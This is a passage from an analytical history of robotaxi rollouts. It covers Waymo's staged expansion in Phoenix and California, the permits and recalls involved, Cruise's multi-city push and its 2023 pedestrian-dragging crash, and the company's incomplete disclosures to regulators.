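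The programme survived the delay of 2020 by more than two years, but missing the 2021 date left Argo in a weak position. Ford had announced five years of funding in February 2017, a schedule that made sense if a service was earning money by 2021. When that money did not come, Argo needed new investors but had little to show them except tests and a few supervised rides. The executives who had championed the plan had also gone. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, note that neither Hackett nor Herbert Diess, his counterpart at Volkswagen, still held his post.

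Argo's timing was also unlucky. Naughton and Raymunt report that it had been considering a stock market listing only 18 months before it closed, but shares in companies such as Urmson's Aurora had since fallen by about 80%. Farley named the difficulty of raising money on public markets as one of roughly ten factors in the decision. A more cautious forecast in 2016 would not have changed that market, though it might have left Ford's directors less disappointed in what they had bought. Waymo was not profitable in 2022 either, but Alphabet kept funding it, and by then anyone in Waymo's Phoenix service area had been able to hail a driverless ride for two years.

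## Phoenix: the first place chosen

In April 2016, about four weeks after Urmson's talk in Austin, Google announced it would start testing in the Phoenix area. At first it presented the desert as a hard place to drive. Jennifer Haroon, who ran the project's business operations, wanted to see how the cars handled "extreme temperatures and dust in the air", according to Claims Journal's *Phoenix Next Test Site for Google Self-Driving Cars* (2016). In July a spokeswoman told Fortune (2016) that Google was also interested in the unusual vegetation and golf-cart crossings of Chandler, the suburb it had chosen as its base.

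Waymo later gave nearly the opposite reasons. Its *Expanding our Footprint in Arizona* (2019) praised the region's "broad, yet complex, city streets", its car-reliant suburban population, and its "gorgeous sunny days". Amanda Ventura-Zink, who handles public affairs for Waymo in Arizona, also cited the 45 mph speed limits. In AZ Big Media's *How Chandler became the center of the self-driving cars industry*, she compared the East Valley, a group of suburbs that includes Chandler, to the empty car park where a beginner learns to drive. The traffic there is also simpler than in a dense city. In a 2025 McKinsey interview, *The inflection point has arrived*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said that San Francisco has much narrower streets and many more cyclists and pedestrians.

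Both sets of reasons can be true, since heat and dust strain the equipment while wide, open roads are easier for the software to handle. By 2019, though, Waymo was citing the weather and the roads to explain its choice, much as Urmson had in Austin.

Arizona's government also wanted the cars. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to "undertake any necessary steps to support the testing and operation" of self-driving vehicles, according to Bisnow's *How Phoenix Became The Self-Driving Car Capital Of The Country*. Residents were curious too, and more than 2,000 people came to an open house the company held in Chandler in 2016, according to City of Chandler's *A Stroll Down Chandler's AV Lane*. In Arizona, unlike in California, Waymo could largely decide when to take each step, so it could not easily blame regulators for later delays.

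### Early riders

A few local families began riding in Waymo's minivans in early 2017. That April, Waymo (2017) invited other residents of the Phoenix area to apply to its early rider programme. It planned to accept hundreds of people, who could travel at any hour within an area about twice the size of San Francisco. Fortune (2017) reported that the towns open to applicants included Chandler, Gilbert, Mesa and Tempe. The rides were free, and a test driver sat behind the wheel. Brown reports in *Self-Driving Cars Are Here* that about 20,000 people applied and some 400 got in.

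On 7 November 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told a conference in Lisbon that some of the minivans were now driving in part of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, reported that there were about 100 of them and that they would eventually cover about 600 square miles. Waymo (2017) promised to invite members of the public into these cars "over the next few months", starting with early riders.

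Waymo roughly kept to that schedule. By March 2018 some early riders could hail a minivan without a driver, although Fortune (2018) described the driverless programme as small. The service area took much longer to grow. At the end of November 2023, six years after the Lisbon speech, it covered a little over 225 square miles, according to Waymo (2023).

### Orders for 82,000 cars

In March 2018 Waymo agreed to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACEs to its fleet, which it said was "enough to drive about a million trips in a typical day" (*Meet our newest self-driving vehicle*, 2018). Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020 and that it would build up to 20,000 of them in the first two years of production, which meant by about 2022. In May, FCA US (2018), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, announced that it would supply up to 62,000 minivans in addition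 to the 600 it had already delivered.

A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. That leaves little time for charging, cleaning or driving empty to the next passenger. At the same rate, all 82,000 cars could have made about four million trips a day.

Waymo has fallen far short of these figures. According to Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025), its cars made over 14 million trips that year, about two weeks' worth at a million a day. The company was then aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, one-seventh of the volume it had described in 2018. It had retired its minivans in 2023, when the fleet was still far smaller than the order. Both orders were maximums, and the million trips a day referred to the Jaguars' capacity rather than expected demand. But Waymo would have had no use for 82,000 cars if it had expected to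 stay in one group of suburbs for several years.

### Krafcik's constraints

Krafcik was much more cautious at a Wall Street Journal conference on 13 November 2018, three weeks before the paid service opened. He said driverless cars were "truly here" but would not be widespread for decades, and he doubted that they would ever drive in every season and all weather. "Autonomy always will have some constraints," he said, according to a CNET report partly reprinted in The Auto Channel's *The Beginning Of The End Of Autonomous Riding Puffery* (2018). Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018) reports that he called the technology "really, really hard" and said Waymo had taken seven years to put its first driverless cars on the road.

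In the CNET report, Krafcik's "decades" referred to how long driverless cars would take to become common. He gave no date for driving in snow, although Jalopnik's *Autonomous Cars Should Be Ready for Snow* took him to mean that the cars would need decades to learn to drive in winter. When he spoke of constraints, he meant that Level 5 would never come. He told CNN Business that Level 5 was "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and unnecessary, because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. Waymo's cars would instead operate in designated areas that expanded over time.

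His forecast did not strictly contradict the orders. Americans own more than 270 million vehicles, so even if Waymo had taken delivery of all 82,000 robotaxis by 2022, they would have been about 0.03% of the total, and driverless cars would still have been rare in most of the country. The forecast and the orders conflicted on pace, because to use the cars, Waymo would have had to multiply its fleet more than a hundredfold in about four years, and it was about to open a service for a few hundred people.

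### The launch of December 2018

Waymo opened its paid service, Waymo One, on 5 December 2018 (Waymo, 2018). Customers could travel at any hour in Chandler, Tempe, Mesa, Gilbert and other parts of the Phoenix area, and saw an estimated price before accepting a trip. At first, only members of the early rider programme could join. Waymo's own drivers stayed in the cars to supervise, a precaution the company said was for riders' "comfort and convenience" (Waymo, 2018).

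The service covered the same 100 square miles as the free programme, and analysts said about 100 of Waymo's 600 minivans would be available for hire, according to Axios' *With baby steps, Waymo launches first self-driving taxi service* (2018). Mike Ramsey of the research firm Gartner said that if Waymo did something similar in every market, covering the country would take "some serious roll out time".

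Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's team in its early years and still thought Waymo the best in the field, was disappointed by the launch of Waymo One in Phoenix. In Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), he wrote that the company had missed its target of "a real service in 2018", since the cars still had safety drivers and the only customers were early riders. Apart from its polish and the fares, he could not see how the service differed from what those riders already had.

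Whether he was right depends on which promise Waymo is held to. The press releases about the Jaguars and the minivans said that Waymo would launch a service in 2018 that the public could use through its app. Waymo did this, if a few hundred preselected residents count as the public. But in May, when Krafcik announced the launch at Google's developer conference, VentureBeat's *Waymo’s self-driving car service is launching in Phoenix later this year* (2018) reported that anyone in the city would be able to hail a car and that nobody would have to sit in the driver's seat. "Anyone in the city" may have been the reporter's reading. The empty seat was certainly part of the plan, though, since Fox News (2018) also reported it and Waymo repeatedly called the coming service "driverless". Templeton's criticism was fair, and he was generous in adding that Waymo might not have missed by much. Waymo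 did not offer the general public driverless rides until 21 months after the end of 2018.

Templeton was less convincing about the cause. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, inside the area where Waymo was preparing to open. Templeton thought the public would not tolerate any more mistakes after her death, and that Waymo could not risk removing its safety drivers so soon. The death must have affected the company's thinking, but Krafcik still repeated the 2018 date in May, seven weeks later.

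The software may not have been ready to drive unsupervised. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Waymo’s Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Is Finally Ready for Prime Time* (2018) mentions reports from that summer that Waymo's cars stopped suddenly and sometimes struggled to turn left across traffic without a green arrow.

### "We don't need new breakthroughs"

A few months after the launch, Waymo's chief technology officer, Dmitri Dolgov, said at a conference in San Francisco that "we don't need new breakthroughs". He was claiming that existing methods would be enough, given time, and he thought the remaining question was how fast Waymo could expand responsibly. Every car in the paid service still had a safety driver at the time. Brown reports that Dolgov also expected major breakthroughs in simulation, decision-making and predicting what other road users would do, and that he said these would speed up the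 work.

In August 2019 Waymo began offering rides with nobody at the wheel to a few hundred early riders in Chandler, who had signed agreements not to discuss the rides publicly. The company has given inconsistent accounts of whether these were its first driverless rides. In December 2018 it said some early riders had already had them, but Panigrahi dates the first to 2019. Perhaps the earlier trips were too few to count as a service.

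Paying Waymo One customers still rode with a safety driver. At its first anniversary, the service had 1,500 monthly users, and Waymo's cars had carried passengers on more than 100,000 trips, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo’s Autonomous Taxi Service Tops 100,000 Rides* (2019). Anyone with a phone could join the waiting list, but Waymo still sent newcomers through the early rider programme first (Waymo, 2019).

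Krafcik was less certain than Dolgov about what remained. In October 2019 he told reporters in Detroit, "I don't know precisely when everything is going to be ready," and declined to say when robotaxis would reach a mass market. According to Claims Journal, he said driverless trucks on fixed routes might catch on sooner. Three months later, in Las Vegas, he said he expected ride-hailing to be the bigger business by 2030.

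Waymo opened its driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). All of its rides would now be driverless, at least in the near term, up from 5–10% earlier that year. Existing Waymo One customers got access first, and they could bring friends and talk about what they had seen. Newcomers were to follow over the next several weeks, but so many signed up that Waymo had to work through a long waiting list before new riders could simply download the app and hail a car.

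Waymo reduced its service area to offer rides without a driver. According to Carscoops, the driverless cars served 50 square miles, and the company planned to bring back safety drivers later that year to cover 100. Early riders had been travelling with a driver in an area of that larger size since 2017.

These cars were the same model of minivan that had carried passengers since 2017, and they used the same fourth-generation Waymo system, so Dolgov's claim held up in Phoenix. The claim is harder to judge elsewhere, because the Jaguars that later replaced the minivans had a fifth-generation system, and whether its improvements amount to a breakthrough depends on what counts as one.

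### Downtown and the airport

Waymo announced in March 2022 that it would expand into downtown Phoenix, about 20 miles from Chandler. On 30 August it began selling driverless rides there to its Trusted Testers, the invited riders who had replaced the early riders. Anyone could already ride in the East Valley. Queen Creek Sun Times' *Waymo announces rider only mode in downtown Phoenix* reports that only employees could ride from downtown to the airport, with a specialist in the driver's seat.

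Those employee trips had been due to start in May. In early November, Waymo (2022) opened the airport route to Trusted Testers at all hours, again with a specialist. On 16 December, Waymo (2022) opened it to everyone, with nobody at the wheel, and doubled the downtown service area. The cars picked up and dropped off passengers at the airport train's 44th Street station rather than at the terminals.

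The airport route went from employees to the general public in about seven months, while the suburbs had taken three and a half years from Waymo's first call for early riders to the public opening. Waymo had also been driving in San Francisco in the meantime, so its experience in the suburbs alone doesn't explain the difference. When it began at the airport, Waymo said its software was drawing on experience from both San Francisco's busy streets and the East Valley's crowded shopping centres and fast roads.

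### What Waymo could learn in a suburb

By the end of 2020 Waymo had shown that a car could carry paying passengers on 45 mph roads with nobody in the driver's seat, which no other company had done as a public service. It had also learned things about passengers that it could hardly have learned on a test track. Krafcik told Smithsonian magazine that people loading groceries at a shop entrance got in the way of those arriving, so riders asked to be picked up near the trolley return instead. Waymo also settled on a chime for passengers who were asleep at the end of a trip.

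The suburbs offered much weaker evidence about safety. Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads by October 2018, nearly all with a safety driver. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even a flawless record would have been little evidence of whether the cars prevented deaths. They would have had to drive many times as far, without safety drivers, to settle the question.

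Phoenix did not show that robotaxis could make money. Most households in the East Valley already own cars, so the area resembled much of America but was not an obvious market for taxis. Waymo had tested in rainy Kirkland, although Lashinsky and Pressman (2020), in *Waymo Is Still an Expensive Science Project in Search of a Business*, complained that it had tested only in fair-weather cities. But Phoenix was the only place where Waymo had paying passengers, and 1,500 monthly users could not support a company that had spent billions.

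Panigrahi sees Phoenix and San Francisco as two extremes of city driving, one fast and the other dense. Waymo hoped that a system able to handle both would manage most cities in between, and he says this proved true in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On that view, Waymo needed the Phoenix suburbs because San Francisco has fewer fast roads to learn on. But driving only in Chandler would have given the company little basis for predicting how its cars would do on a narrow street with vehicles parked on both sides.

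## San Francisco and California: permission by stages

In California, unlike in Arizona, Waymo needed permission from two state agencies before it could remove its safety drivers and charge for rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine companies, decides whether those cars may carry the public and charge fares.

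The system began with the law that Governor Brown signed at Google's headquarters in 2012. It required the California DMV to write rules for testing and public use, but according to the agency, the rules for public use did not take effect until 2 April 2018. Brin's five years had ended the previous autumn, so Google could not lawfully have sold or rented a driverless car to Californians by then, even if it had finished one.

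### What each permit allows

The DMV gives separate permissions for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them, which means putting them into commercial use. Waymo got these in 2014, October 2018 and September 2021, respectively. To deploy, a manufacturer must state the operating conditions its cars are designed for, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The company must apply again before it enlarges the area where it deploys them, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

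The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes the agency's four programmes. The two pilot programmes, created in 2018, are for cars that the DMV still counts as in testing. A company in a pilot may carry members of the public but cannot charge them. The two deployment programmes, created in 2020, let companies charge fares.

| CPUC programme | Safety driver aboard | DMV permit needed | Fares | Waymo admitted |
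|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | Testing with a driver | No | July 2019 |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Deployment | Yes | February 2022 |
| Driverless pilot | No | Testing without a driver | No | November 2022 |
| Driverless deployment | No | Deployment | Yes | August 2023 |

For either driverless programme, the company must also submit a passenger safety plan. It covers problems a human driver would otherwise handle, such as how passengers find the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them.

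Permission to charge fares can be the last obstacle. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was still giving free rides in San Francisco in 2026, even though federal regulators had cleared its vehicle for commercial use and it had begun charging in Las Vegas. It had reached only the pilot stage in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

### The vote of August 2023

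Waymo began carrying selected San Franciscans in 2021. It then held only the drivered pilot permit, so these rides must have had a safety driver. On 28 February 2022 the CPUC (2022) allowed Waymo to charge for supervised rides. The cars could run at any time of day in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, at up to 65 miles per hour, but not in heavy rain or fog, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022).

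Waymo's company history, *Our mission is to be the world's most trusted driver*, dates driverless rides in San Francisco to early 2022, for "employees and the public alike". But public rides appear to have started later, because Waymo had no permission to carry outside passengers without a safety driver until November 2022. Employees could apparently ride under the DMV's testing permit, because the CPUC does not count their trips as passenger service. The CPUC does count trips by guests whom employees bring along, and Waymo later had to correct a report that had left some of them out, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

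Waymo applied for the last permission, to charge for driverless rides, on 12 December 2022. The commissioners granted it by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, after a long and angry public hearing. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had opposed it, complaining that driverless cars had stopped in traffic, held up buses and got in the way of fire crews. They wanted the state to let the fleets grow in smaller steps. At the same meeting the commissioners gave a similar permission to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which lost it within months.

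The commissioners found that Waymo had met the requirements. They treated much of the opposition as disagreement with state policy, and such disagreement is not grounds for rejecting an application that follows the rules. City officials could speak at the hearing but could not vote on the application or veto it.

The commissioners had to vote only because this was Waymo's first application for paid driverless service. The CPUC's staff can approve later changes, including new areas, if the company's safety plan still meets the requirements. After the DMV added parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula to Waymo's area in January 2024, the staff approved paid rides there within seven weeks. Several opponents asked the commissioners to overrule the staff, but the commissioners upheld the approval on 20 June 2024.

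Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone that same month, ten months after the vote, and its Los Angeles service in November. The San Francisco opening required no further permit, because the CPUC's permission does not distinguish between invited riders and the general public. Waymo chose to keep a waiting list during those ten months, as it had in Phoenix.

### San Diego's objections

In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, adding the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. On 28 January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to carry paying passengers there. The first deployment permit had allowed driving in light fog at most, and only on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the approved conditions now included every type of road, every speed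 limit, and all rain and fog. The cars still could not drive without a human aboard when snow or ice widely covered the road.

The CPUC received 29 letters of support, from groups including chambers of commerce, cycling organisations and the National Federation of the Blind of California. It received two protests, both from San Diego. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, feared that stalled Waymos would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example. It also expected Waymo to harm the taxi trade, and argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services operated there. Its taxi advisory committee added that taxis already faced local rules that did not apply to app-based competitors, and asked the CPUC to refuse the application.

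Waymo answered on 24 February that neither body had found any fault in its application or its safety plan. It argued that they were objecting to policy, and that the CPUC had already rejected a local veto because it would create a patchwork of rules. The CPUC's staff agreed, writing that the DMV was responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads and that questions of competition and local control belonged in a separate rule-making process.

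Waymo was right about the procedure, but the result was hard on the transit agency. The staff referred the agency's most practical concern, blocked tracks, to a department that had finished its review before Waymo applied to the CPUC. The concern still had some influence, perhaps indirectly. On 1 May the staff asked Waymo for more information on how it would protect riders during major disruptions and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo filed a description of its procedures two weeks later, and nobody protested the filing.

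The worry looked more reasonable after 4 July, when Waymos appeared to block San Francisco streets following the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo said that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several of its vehicles, but it is unclear from this how much of the congestion they had caused. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new rules on driverless taxis during large events and emergencies. The CPUC approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August.

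### From permission to service

The approval let Waymo start charging for driverless rides across the whole area that day, but the company did not do so. It said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego, and that it was still validating its technology in Sacramento (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego on 1 September, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). That was slightly later than the "mid-2026" the company had forecast in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The CPUC's review may not have been the only reason for the delay, since in early July Waymo was still preparing to remove the safety drivers from its San Diego cars and planned to carry only employees at first.

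| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval of paid driverless rides | Waymo opened to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | January 2024 | March 2024 | November 2024 |
| San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 |

Waymo took ten months after the DMV's approval to open its service to the public in Los Angeles, and nearly eleven in San Diego. The wait after the CPUC's approval fell from eight months in Los Angeles to two in San Diego because the CPUC took much longer over the San Diego application, and Waymo used that time to test there.

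### Freeways

California has no separate permit for freeways. The DMV had included them in Waymo's approved conditions by March 2025, but for months afterwards only employees and their guests rode on them. In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, though only to some riders at first, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). On the same day, it extended its Bay Area service down the Peninsula to San José, including the kerb outside the city's airport. The trip between San Francisco and San José is about 50 miles, which few people would want to travel on city streets.

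Waymo also needed permission from San Francisco's airport to operate there. Waymo (2025) told the CPUC in September 2025 that it had obtained this permission, and passengers began riding there the following January.

Waymo stopped the freeway service after about six months. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Nobody was hurt, and the cars hit nothing. One passenger wrote on 19 May that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) dates the halt to the same day.

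In June, Waymo filed a recall with the federal road-safety agency covering 3,871 vehicles, according to EVwire. Waymo owned the cars, and the recall was a software update. According to the defect description quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one at speed by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second fault suggests that a car could detect a closure and still drive into it to avoid another hazard.

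Waymo said its vehicles passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Thirteen failures in two months is a tiny fraction of that, but the daily figure includes construction zones on all roads. The 13 failures all happened on freeways, where cars move fast and the people behind the cones may be on foot.

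The halt did not require any change to Waymo's permits. The conditions the DMV approved set an outer limit, within which the company can restrict its cars by place, hour, road or weather whenever it chooses. City streets stayed open, so most passengers could still travel, but more slowly.

Freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that passengers had to join an "interest list" and wait for approval, and that an approved rider's car might still avoid the freeway. Waymo reopened freeways much as it opens cities, starting in one place with a limited group of riders. Barmann and EVwire both describe a six-week interruption, perhaps counting from the recall. Counting from 19 May, Phoenix was without freeway rides for ten weeks, and California for slightly longer.

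### Rides and empty miles

Companies with CPUC permits must report their rides and mileage every quarter, which makes California the best place to follow Waymo's growth. Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures for July to September 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, its busiest month in the state. That is about 357,000 a week, more than a third of the million weekly rides it aimed to reach nationally by the end of the year.

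The record came after a poor summer. In July and August, Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week, and the quarter's total of 4.08 million was 3% below the previous quarter's. Ridership in September was 50% above September 2025 but only 8% above the weekly peak of April 2026. The dip roughly coincided with the freeway halt, which probably explains part of it.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California during the quarter, 18% more than in the previous quarter, but made slightly fewer passenger trips. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Miles without a rider accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase.

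Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next passenger and go back to charge. Hubbard suggests that the increase may have come from Waymo having more cars than customers, sending cars to prepare new areas, or positioning them badly while the freeways were only partly open. The freeway explanation seems the weakest. Freeways were closed for about six weeks of the spring quarter and little more than four weeks of the summer one, so the empty share should have fallen if the closure had been the main cause. Preparing San Diego fits the timing better, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

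According to the same reports, remote assistants dealt with 161,824 stops in the quarter, about one for every 200 miles, a rate that had not changed since spring. The need for help therefore rises with mileage, and a fleet that drives half its miles empty has to pay for assistance on those miles too. Collisions, including any contact however slight, fell from 291 to 201.

Waymo compiles the reports behind all these numbers, and the CPUC withholds parts of them as confidential at Waymo's request. Outsiders cannot rebuild the totals from individual trips, but they can check whether the totals agree. Passenger rides averaged 4.25 miles, so 4.08 million rides come to 17.3 million miles. That is 52% of all miles driven, which is consistent with the reported 48% driven empty.

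### A map of permission

Waymo's report for the summer listed 6,298 census tracts, which are small districts of a few thousand residents each that the US Census Bureau uses for statistics. Earlier reports had listed 1,796, a number that Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* also gives for the end of 2025. If these counts measured service, Waymo would have more than tripled its territory in California in three months, while giving fewer rides.

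The new tracts lie in 18 counties, the same number that the CPUC approved in August, and the public version of the report does not show how many trips took place in each tract. Hubbard calls the larger area "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth". Robotaxi Tracker's figures for late 2025 support his view. Waymo extended its service to San José that November, but the number of tracts did not change because Waymo had already received permission for San José in the spring.

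Even with both permits, Waymo has to finish its own testing in each new city and find somewhere to charge and clean the cars. So people in Sacramento still couldn't hail a Waymo in September 2026, although they were inside its reported area and both agencies had approved paid driverless rides there.

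## Cruise: many cities at once

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, tested mainly in its crowded home city, while Waymo was preparing its first service in the suburbs of Phoenix. Like Ford, GM set a date, telling investors on 30 November 2017 that it expected to have self-driving cars on city streets in 2019, in a taxi-like service. Dan Ammann, GM's president, said that safety would be "the deciding factor" in when the company removed the driver, as Vanian (2017) reported for Fortune.

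By April 2019, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was declining to repeat the 2019 launch date. White (2019) reports in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* that Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, abandoned the date in July because the cars needed more testing, and that he did not set a new one. He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that there was still "a clear line of sight" to regulatory approval and a rollout in San Francisco.

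Cruise started driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and charged its first driverless fares in June 2022, according to an investigation report it filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The fares came two and a half years after the original deadline, but still more than a year before Waymo's in the city.

GM's revenue forecast was much more ambitious than its launch date. In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. If all of that came from $20 rides, Cruise would have to provide 2.5 billion rides a year, compared with the roughly 14 million Waymo provided in 2025. Kyle Vogt, the Cruise co-founder who took over from Ammann, set a nearer target of $1 billion in revenue for 2025. San Francisco alone could not have supported either figure for long, so Cruise needed other cities quickly.

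### The argument for a hard city

Vogt told reporters in 2017 that Cruise had chosen San Francisco because its streets were exponentially more complex, which gave his engineers more examples of difficult situations to work on, according to Government Technology. A car there might have to cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked van, or make way for an ambulance, while a car in a quiet suburb could drive for days without doing either.

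Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2019 that Cruise also believed it could deploy its cars in large numbers in simpler suburbs once they had mastered San Francisco. Vogt thought that testing in the hardest places first would get Cruise "to scale faster than starting with the easier ones". *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF* (Crowe, 2021) contrasted this view with Waymo's start in easier surroundings.

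The argument about learning is a good reason to test in San Francisco, but not to remove the driver there first. A company can learn to handle the city's double-parked vans with a safety driver in the seat and still go driverless first somewhere easier. The argument about transfer is weaker, because San Francisco is not harder in every respect. Its traffic is slow, and the speed limit where Cruise had its worst crash was 25 mph. Fast suburban roads test a car in other ways, which is partly why Waymo wanted experience of both.

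San Francisco was also politically difficult, since its officials were already complaining about stalled driverless cars and resisting larger fleets. In September 2023, Vogt called the city "one of the most challenging markets in the country" and said Cruise was "influenced heavily" by what happened there, according to Mission Local (2023).

### The expansion of 2022 and 2023

Cruise's first paid driverless rides were at night, in part of San Francisco. It got its permits for Phoenix in September 2022, and by the end of the year it was giving some driverless rides there and in Austin. This is the best evidence for Vogt's argument, since Waymo had needed three and a half years to get from its first early riders to a public opening in Phoenix. But the new services were small and ran for less than a year, too short a time to show how well the software had transferred.

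In 2023 Cruise announced or began work in about ten more cities, including Dallas, Miami, Nashville and Los Angeles. It started selling night-time rides in central Houston that October. The public could not yet ride in most of the other cities.

Recall notices give a rough idea of the fleet's growth. A software recall in April 2023 covered 300 vehicles, according to *Ads software error may cause crash*, and one in November covered 950. The comparison is imprecise because the April recall applied only to certain software versions, and some of the 950 may not have been in service.

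On 10 August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, one of its cars entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger in the Cruise car. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, but it kept preparing to open in other cities.

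### The collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise's lane first. As she did, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

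She was, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Exponent concluded that the second impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have prevented it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in part. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) cites a calculation in Exponent's report that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Stopping from the car's speed takes roughly 14 feet of hard braking,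 so the car would have had to respond within about a quarter of a second. Few people could do that, but developers of driverless cars often cite fast reactions as an advantage over human drivers. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that doing so would have given the car more time.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Just before the impact, its lidar had detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

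The car dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. It had sent a request to Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over by the time they connected. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

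Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to complaints about its cars blocking traffic. If so, a lesson Cruise took from San Francisco made this crash worse. Requiring a person's approval before the car moved again after any collision that might involve a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging. A safety driver probably would have prevented it too. The woman survived with severe injuries.

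### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed its regulators that day. Cruise's staff planned to play the regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions.

Quinn Emanuel found that this approach failed repeatedly. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, the presenter's internet connection faltered and the officials did not see the whole video. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports on the crash. Hours after Cruise's leaders knew that the car had moved again, the company's press officers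 were still telling journalists that it had stopped immediately after the impact.

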